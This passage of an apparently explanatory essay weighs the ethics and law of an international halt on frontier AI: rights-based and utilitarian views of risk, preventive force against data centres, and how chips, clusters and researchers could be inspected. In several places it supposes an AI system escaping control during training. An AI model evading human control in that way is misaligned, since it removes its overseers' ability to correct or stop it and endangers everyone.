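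There is no authority over states. Kant held that states should leave this condition too, ideally by forming a state of states with power to coerce its members. He knew that rulers would refuse to give up so much, so he proposed instead a league that could not force states to do anything and that they could leave at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars still disagree about which of the two he preferred. In one passage, Kant even suggests that states may go to war to bring about a more lawful condition. This raises the problem of the unwilling neighbour again on a larger scale, because every state could claim to be fighting to create an authority that would have approved of its war.

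### Coercing one innocent person to protect five

Kant's argument doesn't justify coercing someone who has done nothing wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether preventing a greater amount of coercion does. In a hypothetical case, six kidnappers are holding five people and plan to keep them for a year. The sheriff can arrest the kidnappers, who will then each spend a year in jail, or he can accept their offer to release the five if he puts an innocent man they hate in jail for a year. Each year of confinement counts as one unit of coercion.

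| What the sheriff does | Total coercion | Coercion of innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Jails the innocent man | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests the kidnappers | 6 | 0 |

Someone who wanted to minimize total coercion, and counted only this case, would have to jail the innocent man and, worse, think it better to do nothing than to arrest the kidnappers. Hayek could reply that arrests deter future kidnappers and so reduce total coercion over the years. They probably do, but it would be strange if the five captives' claim to a rescue depended on that. The mistake is to treat a kidnapper's year in jail as equally bad as a captive's year in a cellar.

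Counting only violations of rights is better. Arresting the kidnappers then scores zero and is the best choice. If the sheriff can't find them, jailing the innocent man is one violation and doing nothing is five, so by this count he should jail the man. He need not be sure that the kidnappers will keep their word. If the chance that they will is *q*, jailing the man leads to an expected 1 + 5(1 − *q*) violations, which is fewer than five whenever *q* is above 20 per cent.

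Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, calls this way of thinking a "utilitarianism of rights" because it seeks to minimise rights violations as a utilitarian seeks to minimise unhappiness. His example is an official who punishes a man he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that is killing and burning in a town. In the version in Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, the mob has ten potential victims and the punishment is execution.

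Nozick instead treats rights as side-constraints, which are limits on what one may do to people, even to prevent others from violating the same limits more often. The sheriff may do what he can for the five captives, except jail the innocent man. He faces no dilemma because, as another set of notes from Pomona College explains, Nozick's theory forbids him to violate the man's rights but does not require him to rescue anybody.

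Arresting the kidnappers breaks no such constraint. The rights in Nozick's theory protect people against unprovoked attack, and the kidnappers have provoked the sheriff. They can also end the matter at any time by letting the captives go, while the innocent man has no such way out. Jailing him helps only because it pleases the kidnappers, so the sheriff would be using him. The sheriff does not use the kidnappers by arresting them, since he gains nothing from their existence. So it is a mistake to describe an arrest and a frame-up as two cases of coercing a few people to protect more.

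Conscription is harder to classify. Hayek thought it might be necessary to repel an invader who would coerce people far more, and he credited it with keeping the Swiss free for so long. Most conscripts have threatened nobody, though. They share in the protection, unlike the man in the sheriff's jail, but by Nozick's standards they are still innocent people whom the state forces to serve others.

Nozick used the distinction between goals and constraints to answer a charge of inconsistency. He imagined an "ultraminimal state", which forbids private force but protects only those who pay for protection. Its supporter claims to care about rights above everything, yet leaves the poor undefended. Nozick replies that this would be inconsistent only if the supporter wanted to minimise violations of rights. His position is consistent if he holds instead that nobody may violate rights and that failing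 to protect someone violates no rights. Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

It can still seem irrational to refuse to commit one violation when the result is five. Nozick answers that people lead separate lives. A man may sensibly go to the dentist because he will suffer less later, but when an official makes one man suffer to spare others, nothing compensates that man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian need not believe that society is a big person who trades one pain for another, because he can simply say that less suffering is better, whoever suffers it. And even if the benefit to the five does not outweigh the loss to the one, it takes a further argument to show that the sheriff would wrong him. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011)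 objects that Nozick slides from the claim that rights partly limit the pursuit of good results to the claim that they limit it entirely. Nozick himself left open whether one may break a constraint to avert "catastrophic moral horror". That would be a large exception, since someone who would not jail an innocent man to save five people might well do it to save five million.

### Those who think the paradox stands

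In *Critique of Violence* (1921), Walter Benjamin doubted that anyone could separate lawful force from violence as neatly as Kant does. He distinguished violence that makes law from violence that preserves it. Revolutionaries or conquerors establish a legal order without any law authorising them. Afterwards the state uses police and soldiers to preserve that order, and it suppresses private violence partly because any force outside the law threatens the law itself, whatever its purpose. Eventually some rival force grows strong enough to overthrow the order and establish another. Benjamin hoped that people might break this cycle, and thought they already settle many disputes by talking.

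Kant's answer to the point about origins is that a state's authority comes from the kind of order it maintains, however it began. He thought that even inquiring into its beginning could be dangerous. This is a sufficient reply if Benjamin meant that a state founded by violence can never be legitimate. But Benjamin also observed that the police both make law and preserve it, because they intervene "for security reasons" where no clear rule applies. If enforcers generally do this, Hayek's known general rules protect people less than he hoped, because officers still exercise the discretion he wanted to keep out.

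Leo Tolstoy rejected force altogether. In *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* (1894) he took literally Jesus's command not to resist evil, and concluded that a Christian may not serve as a soldier, a policeman or a judge. To unbelievers he argued that people disagree about what is evil, so if each may use force against whatever he considers evil, they will fight without end, and that no ruler has yet found a standard everybody accepts. He also rejected rulers' claim to protect the good from the wicked, because he thought that winning and keeping power takes pride, cunning and cruelty, which makes the wicked more likely to rule.

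Tolstoy's principle is consistent. In Nozick's terms, it is a side-constraint without an exception for wrongdoers, and no number of captives would refute it. Its terrible consequences would fall on the captives in the cellar, who may never have agreed to bear them. Tolstoy's remark about rulers generalises about their character and is surely too sweeping, because voters have often removed rulers who then left peacefully.

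In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer accepts that people may use force to defend themselves and others, and asks why governments may do so much more. He imagines a villager who catches vandals, locks them in his basement, and then demands that his neighbours pay him for the service. Nobody would think the neighbours owed him money, and most people would object to him imprisoning the vandals. Huemer examines the usual explanations of why a government is different, including consent, democracy and good results, and concludes that they all fail. He thinks a state has the same limited licence as a passenger in a leaking lifeboat, who may perhaps force the others to bail if they will all drown otherwise, but may not then take their money.

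This challenges only the second half of Kant's argument, which relies on a public authority. A version of the same challenge led Nozick to write his book. The economist Murray Rothbard had argued that even a state that only protects rights has to violate them, and Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) concedes that if rights can never be overridden, "most forms of government we’re familiar with lack moral legitimacy". Some people will take that as a reason to give up on government, and others as a reason to think that rights can sometimes be overridden. Kant would say that Huemer's villager is a danger because he is judge in his own case, and that only a public court can solve this problem. But a court can solve it only if somebody can hold the court to its rules.

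### From coercion to domination

Philip Pettit and other philosophical republicans make that control the central question. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with him, even if that power is never used. They call this domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Republicans consider him unfree because his master could start whipping him tomorrow. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood.

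The reverse can also happen. Suppose a colony's rulers mostly ignore it, and after independence the new government passes many more laws. People there may face more coercion than before, but they are no longer subject to a power they could not control. Pettit's example is a woman, Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her that evening, he is interfering with her, but on terms she set.

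If the aim is to prevent domination, a government can coerce people without defeating that aim, as long as its power is effectively controlled. Republican theorists disagree about what control requires. Some think reliable, publicly known rules that bind whoever holds power are enough, which is close to Hayek's position. Others think the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. On either view, Hobbes's sovereign dominates his subjects even if he never harms any of them.

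Critics since the eighteenth century have suspected that talk of domination is a roundabout way of asking how likely people are to suffer interference. Pettit answers that people with a master are dominated even if the master is certain to stay kind. The critics have a point, though, because a power that nobody will ever use seems a lesser evil than one that somebody uses daily. Freedom from domination also isn't enough, because a well-controlled enforcer can still coerce too much. A community might regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail, always by fair and well-controlled procedures, and most people would not want to live there.

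### Contradictions, costs and facts

A contradiction, strictly speaking, is a set of claims that cannot all be true, whatever the facts are. Someone who says that no one may ever coerce anyone, but that the police may coerce kidnappers, contradicts himself. So does someone who promises to abolish all coercion by threatening those who would otherwise use it. Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" is also contradictory if it means that a man isn't being coerced when his fellow citizens force him to obey. Few people defend any of these views when they are stated explicitly.

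Using coercion to prevent coercion can do harm without being a contradiction. In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, the philosopher Michael Garnett argues that the word "coercion" refers to both a type of wrong and a type of harm. A jailed kidnapper has suffered the harm, but if Kant is right, nobody has wronged him. People who want the least coercion, or who permit it only against wrongdoers, openly accept harms of this kind. The dispute over whether a sheriff may jail an innocent man to free five captives is about which harms one person may impose on another, and neither side is being inconsistent.

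Calling these disputes paradoxes understates how many of them depend on facts. Hobbes and Locke could have compared deaths under strong rulers with deaths in civil wars. Popper needed to show that the intolerant were winning, and Benjamin needed to show that the police make up the rules as they go. Pettit asks of any enforcer whether the people under its power can control it, and answering that also requires looking at the institution.

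A halt to frontier AI is therefore not self-contradictory merely because it involves threats, unless its supporters share Tolstoy's view of force, which few do. But Kant's argument justifies those threats only if training a forbidden model wrongs other people before it has harmed any of them, which depends partly on how dangerous the model is. The argument also requires a public authority above states, and none exists. A council of the United States and China would not be such an authority for a country with no say in it. That country would be in the position of the American colonists. Joseph Priestley thought they were unfree even under light taxes, because a parliament that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

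## Whether force is justified against uncertain dangers and unwilling states

Kant's argument permits coercion only against someone who is doing wrong, such as a man who locks his neighbour in a cellar. It is less clear that a company training a very capable AI model is doing wrong, because it has confined nobody, intends no harm and may sincerely believe that none will follow. Anyone who wants to stop it by force has to explain how it wrongs people whom it has not hurt and may never hurt.

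### Whether a risk can wrong someone

Nozick spends a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* on this difficulty. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary around him, and asks why others should not be free to cross it as long as they pay for the damage. Part of his answer is that people would live in fear even if they knew they would be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a man says that he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. People whose arms he never breaks will be afraid too, and nobody will pay them for it. Nozick concludes that society may forbid such acts outright.

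A risky act is harder to classify, because it may never cross anyone's boundary. Nozick considers a rule that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to that person (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed amount. But believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so the amount could be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian has an expected harm of one cent, and a driver might impose that much just by going past. The rule would therefore forbid driving, and Nozick could find no principled place to draw a different line. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's case for a minimal state fails at every step, but even if it does, anyone who believes in rights still faces the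 puzzle about risk.

Virtually everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so a right against risk could forbid almost any action. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in a 2012 survey. Rights theorists can set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or they can allow infringements and demand compensation for each. According to *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, both solutions have serious practical problems, and the idea of a right against risk probably fails without a good account of the threshold.

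Others are more hopeful. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong people even when nothing happens, because it takes away safe choices they would otherwise have had. According to Jotwell's review of his book, he derives the permissible level of risk from contractarian principles (roughly, rules that people could justify to one another). Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to respect both the people at risk and the people whose activities endanger them. Someone could accept either account and still be unsure how large a risk is too large.

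Nozick describes three policies towards a risky activity. Society could ban it, allow it if those who carry it out compensate the people they actually harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. Endörfer expects compensation for actual harm to play a large part in any compromise over highly beneficial activities, because banning them would sacrifice too much. Such compensation works for railways and factories but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or collect it. Paying everyone in advance is possible in principle, but at $10 million a life, compensating 8 billion people for a 1 per cent risk of death would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even a 0.01 per cent risk would cost $8 trillion.

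Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life, since each gains the freedom to do the same. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, so most people would bear the risk from AI without wanting the matching freedom. They might gain better medicine instead, and an AI company's best defence is that its work is worth the danger. Nozick accepts that a society may permit trains but forbid a game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to bystanders, because trains are more valuable. But someone has to be entitled to decide which risks are worth taking, and nobody is entitled to make that decision for all states.

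### Eighty million expected deaths

Suppose a company's next training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that the run kills nobody.

A utilitarian would forbid the run unless its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. *Risk Ethics* explains that, on this view, it makes no moral difference whether a person endangers himself or somebody else. A utilitarian must also count the harm that enforcement might do. If bombing the data center had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of the danger and on whether a rival would soon train the same model anyway.

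| Chance that the run kills everyone | Expected deaths from the run | Expected deaths prevented if bombing ends the danger | Expected deaths prevented if bombing removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 80 million | 8 million |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 160 million |

If the risk is 20 per cent, bombing prevents more deaths than it is expected to cause, even if it removes only a tenth of the danger. At 0.01 per cent it does not, however much of the danger it removes, and if the model would lead to medicines that save two million lives, the training run is expected to save more lives than it takes. At 1 per cent, whether bombing prevents more deaths than it causes depends on the rival.

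A rights-based view considers the risk to each person separately. If the risk of death is 1 per cent, the company is doing something like holding a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet to each person's head. On this view, nobody may do that to a stranger for profit, and it hardly matters whether there is one stranger or 8 billion. A 20 per cent risk is worse than Russian roulette. A 0.01 per cent risk is close to an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. Most people accept that risk, but no single driver imposes all of it, and most of those who face it also use the roads.

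But the same view makes it harder to justify the bombing. A war that killed a billion people would kill one person in eight, so a 1 per cent chance of it exposes the average person to a one-in-800 risk of death. Most of those people have nothing to do with the company. Someone who condemns the training run because it risks strangers' lives cannot ignore the risk to these people, even if an attack would reduce the expected number of deaths.

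Experts' estimates span the whole table. Dean Ball's figure is the 0.01 per cent in the top row. Scher and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are for AI in general, and the risk any one company adds may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues consider even 10 per cent unacceptable.

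A builder who sincerely believes the lowest risk estimate may not deserve blame, but that doesn't make his project safe. A state can take away an epileptic's driving licence without thinking him wicked. Nozick suggests the state may owe him compensation, because he loses an ordinary freedom and might never have hurt anyone. But he thinks you owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. By that reasoning, a company stopped at a 20 per cent risk has no claim to compensation. A country that never planned a frontier model but loses ordinary processors to the draft treaty's embargo is more like the epileptic, so it may be owed some.

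### How close an attack must be

Even if a dangerous project wrongs people, that alone does not entitle states to use force against it. The usual test for striking first comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence could excuse this only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in The Statesman. He also required that the force not be excessive. According to *The Merits of the Case*, scholars still disagree about whether the raid met these conditions.

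The UN Charter of 1945 seems stricter, since *Article 51* preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, concludes that pre-emptive strikes are illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. Weller (2026), in *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal*, would let a state strike once its enemy has readied its weapons for an immediate attack and decided to launch it, as he thinks Egypt had before Israel struck first in 1967. A looser reading would let a state strike at its last chance to stop an attack, however far off the attack is. Even then, according to Völkerrechtsblog, the enemy must have irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and there must be no peaceful alternative left.

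Few lawyers accept preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may arise later. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* argues that a possible attack at some indeterminate time falls far outside both Article 51 and the Caroline test.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless base Article XII of their draft on Article 51, reasoning that superintelligence could arrive so fast that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But their draft permits force against anyone who is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or who "imminently intends" to, even if no attack is imminent. The draft's other limits on force come closer to what Webster demanded. But a laboratory that loses control of its model has not decided to attack anyone, so even the last-chance reading doesn't cover it. Under current law, the appeal to self-defence fails in nearly all the cases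 Scher and colleagues wrote it for.

The most recent precedent, the attacks on Iran, does not establish that anticipatory force against AI development would be lawful. Israel and the United States called their June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites anticipatory and collective self-defence, but both Völkerrechtsblog and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) judge them unlawful. An article in JUSTICE (2026) argues that they were lawful, citing Iran's missiles, its nuclear program and its decades of threats to destroy Israel. When the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, an analysis listed in Just Security's *Anticipatory self-defense* found its claim of pre-emptive self-defence not credible. Even the argument in JUSTICE relies on open hostility, which a careless AI company may not have.

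A plea of necessity would suit an accident better. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast, and other states hardly objected. But the owners had already abandoned the ship, and under the UN International Law Commission's rules necessity does not excuse aggression against another state. The Security Council offers a clearer legal route. Article 42 of the UN Charter (United Nations, 2016) lets it use air, sea or land forces when it considers sanctions inadequate, and it can act against a threat to peace before any attack. Article XII does not require the Council's permission, which Britain, France or Russia could veto even if the United States and China agreed.

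The law could be wrong. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Webster's test was too strict. He would let a state strike first if its enemy clearly means to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He rejected wars against a rival that is merely growing stronger, because states would then be at war constantly. David Luban has argued that allowing preventive war only against threats from rogue states might avoid this. Jeff McMahan has objected that preventive war kills soldiers who have so far done nothing to make them fair targets. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed allowing preventive force if states had to justify it to others beforehand and answer for it afterwards. Their proposal is the closest of these to Article XII, though the draft provides only for the review afterwards.

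Walzer's test still requires an enemy who means harm. Nozick's explanation of why a state may strike first depends less on hostile intent. He imagines that country Y will switch on a new device within a week, and that the device has some probability of conquering country X and otherwise has no effect. X may attack first, even if the probability is only a few per cent. But if Y is merely arming, and experts think it just as likely to attack within ten years, X may not attack first, because Y would still have to decide to do wrong. Nozick would therefore let X stop an act that is dangerous without any further wrong decision, or one that Y has planned as a step towards a wrong.

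If the fear is that a government will use superintelligence to conquer its neighbours, that government has yet to decide to do so, and Nozick's principle usually requires the neighbours to wait, even though they will be weaker later. If the fear is that a system will escape control during training, the danger depends on no further decision once the run begins. The case for force is therefore much stronger against an uncontrollable system than against a powerful but obedient one. An empty data center is harmless until somebody decides how to use it, so the case for force is weaker there than against a training run, unless the owner already plans a forbidden run. Article XII can apply even earlier, to hidden stocks of chips and forbidden research, if their purpose is superintelligence.

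### People and states that never agreed

Governments that join the treaty agree to Article XII on behalf of their citizens, some of whom cannot vote their government out. The same is true of most treaties, but this one, unlike most, lets other members bomb a building where those citizens work.

A state that stays out can appeal to Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. The United States and China therefore cannot outlaw a data center in India by a treaty between themselves. They can promise not to punish each other for destroying it, but the right to destroy it would have to come from general international law. A treaty rule can bind outsiders as custom if nearly all states come to follow it as law, though a state that objects from the start can usually remain exempt.

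Defenders of a halt can answer that a country training a superintelligence is risking the lives of people everywhere without their consent. Nozick would allow someone to cross another person's boundary without permission only if asking first is impossible or very costly, the act causes no general fear, and the person who crosses pays compensation afterwards. Asking 8 billion people would be very costly, but a project that might kill them all would cause general fear, and if it did kill them, nobody would be left to compensate. The holdout therefore has weak grounds to complain that nobody asked for its own consent.

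The argument also applies to the enforcer. If nobody may endanger everyone without everyone's consent, then each person on earth has a veto. Someone in Kenya could veto a training run, and also an airstrike that might start a nuclear war. Taken literally, the principle leads back to the problem of paralysis. A more workable version would require the consent of institutions that represent the people at risk, which would count against any country that acts alone, whether it is building AI or bombing to prevent it.

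A council of the United States and China does not represent most of those people, since about four-fifths of them live elsewhere. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they expect it may later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Countries that could be harmed by AI but could not create the danger themselves might therefore never get a vote, even as others gain one because they could create it.

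A group can stop a danger without ruling the person who poses it. Villagers who take away a neighbour's dynamite do not become his government, but they come closer to it if they also decide how much dynamite each house may keep and change the limit whenever they like, without giving him a say. The council would have that power over chips, though its own members would have to observe the same limits. Giving outsiders votes and letting an independent body review each use of force would considerably weaken the objection that the council rules them, but would slow the council somewhat.

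Better evidence could narrow the dispute. If researchers learned to predict whether a particular training run would escape control, estimates might converge enough for most governments to agree on which runs to stop. Past strikes provide evidence about how often strikes work and how often they start wars. But no forecast can establish how large a risk one country may impose on another without its consent, or whose estimate should decide while experts disagree. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the airstrike, because one compares the expected deaths and the other thinks nobody may risk strangers' lives, even to save more lives.

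## How much surveillance a halt would need

A coalition can question, sanction or bomb only the projects it knows about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find them by tracking AI chips, much as inspectors already track uranium. Matthew Barnett expects it to end up policing cheap computers and conversations between researchers. Both could be right at different times, because the coalition has to monitor every group of chips large enough for a dangerous project, and developers keep learning to do the same work with fewer chips.

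### Chip factories and sales

AI chips come from fewer places than uranium does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under Article VI of the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips made by the same processes, partly by the chips' memory, so most people who buy electronics in member countries would not notice the inspections.

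Companies that trade in AI chips would notice more. Their government would have to give two weeks' notice of every transfer and wait for approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Governments could try out some checks now while enforcing ordinary export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several by how much they intrude. Comparing a buyer's stated use of the chips with its line of business doesn't intrude at all, while asking the buyer at short notice to return chips is relatively invasive.

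### Data centers

Under Article V, members must list every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s within 120 days, with chip serial numbers where possible, and update the list every 90 days. Inspectors would then work at the declared sites, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Owners would keep their chips, though a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

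Governments already place inspectors in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector on site. Internationally, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Monitoring large data centers is comparable to monitoring uranium.

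Small data centers are much harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples around a suspected site, but chips leave no comparable physical trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings. Governments would still have to search for chips that companies have already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search to be the first part of a treaty to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues, whose own limit is 16 H100s, are unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 and think that finding clusters below 100 might be quite difficult.

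The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If even a tenth of the remaining 4.5 million were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have 4,500 places to find, more than six times the number of declared nuclear facilities. Governments could trace more chips than Epoch AI did, because they can demand sales records and question technicians. But they would then be investigating many ordinary businesses to find a few illegal projects.

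Under Article X, the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council ordered a surprise inspection. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a right to similar inspections, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has yet used it.

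### What the chips are doing

The draft lets people keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. The export-control specialist found no way to detect only the dangerous computations, but Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that might be good enough. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. They would have to inspect the cables but wouldn't need to see the code. The slow connections might also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video.

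Inspectors could instead rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. This would expose a company's code and require a data center that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's network traffic from outside the chips, but inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence this provides. If inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Customers would then lose a lawful service because the inspectors' methods were not good enough.

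None of this requires anyone to read what people ask a chatbot, as long as the chatbot cannot do AI research. Scher suggests that if it can, automatic filters could check users' requests and the model's answers for forbidden research. AI companies already use such filters to catch people who want help with biological weapons. A halt would then make a filter for AI research compulsory and allow foreign inspectors to check that it was running everywhere. This monitoring would affect the average person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to leave alone.

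### Researchers

A new algorithm is harder to detect than a data center, so Article IX has inspectors question people. American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who used to do forbidden research or now works in a related field, perhaps with somebody from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The nearest precedent for tracking jobs is a gentler program, an international center that from 1994 helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work, partly to keep them from selling their skills to a government that wanted a bomb.

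Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Two large governments could manage regular interviews with 5,000 people. But the rules also cover "adjacent" work, so the number of people watched would depend on how officials interpreted that word.

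Article X relies on whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against them, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and has member states offer asylum to them and their families. This is the least intrusive way to discover a secret project because it doesn't require monitoring anyone. But it works only if someone on the project is worried enough to leave their country.

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 measures for checking or supporting a research ban. Some go far beyond interviews, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where personal devices are forbidden, sting operations and polygraph tests. Scher doesn't endorse them all, and warns that some might prove undesirable and that, without safeguards, governments could misuse them for political repression. He also says that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. Nuclear secrecy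 is a precedent for some of these measures. Since 1946, American law has treated information about bomb design as secret from the moment it is created. But the methods of machine learning are already widely known, so a government would be restricting people who had learned and practised them openly.

### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart think governments could, within a year, set up a chip register, count chips in data centers, study satellite photographs and track key experts. They estimate that chips able to report their own location would take two to four years. A small monitoring processor, sealed beside an existing AI chip in a tamper-proof case, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on such devices. Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews and traditional intelligence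 work straightforward ways to check research, while most ways of checking what chips are doing still need much more development.

A halt that began now would therefore rely on the methods that intrude most on the people inspected. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this but remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections can be deployed today but notes that they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Better devices could later replace some inspectors if rival governments came to trust the devices.

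### How long a limit of sixteen chips would last

The dispute about ordinary computers depends on a short calculation. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft uses to define its capacity. At half that speed, 16 of them perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. The time they need to reach the draft's upper limit is

**10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4 years.**

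(Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume a faster 8-bit format.) Suppose that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years, the same 16 chips can produce an equally capable model in 4 ÷ *r*^*t* years. If *r* is 3, then after three years they need about 54 days. After about 4.2 years, the training run takes less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring.

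| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time on 16 H100s after three years | Years until the job falls below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 54 days | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 7 days | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | 4 hours | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 10 minutes | 1.1 |

Published estimates of *r* cover nearly the whole table. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3, based on the cost of running open models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, gets 16 or 60 from the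 same data, depending on the method of averaging. It forecasts about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much models improve each year on a fixed computing budget, and its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest.

These rates may not apply to someone with 16 chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have looked much smaller if developers had not kept adding computing power. A halt would stop them from adding it, so progress on small clusters might be much slower than the table suggests. That would help the defenders, but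 the evidence is partly extrapolated and ends in 2023. Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement really comes from better training data, which might help small projects too.

The table also starts from a model that Scher and colleagues consider safe. If a dangerous model would take 1,000 times as much computing with today's methods, it would take another 6.3 years to come within the limit if the computing needed fell 3-fold each year, or another 2.3 years if it fell 20-fold. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, so nobody knows how much extra time a halt would have.

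### Restricting research or watching smaller machines

If research continues, the coalition can preserve the four-year barrier only by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters. With a 3-fold yearly reduction, the limit has to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years, and it falls below one chip after two and a half. With a 6-fold reduction, it falls below one chip in about a year and a half. Governments would then have to track individual chips and eventually consumer computers, as the critics predict. The draft restricts research to avoid this.

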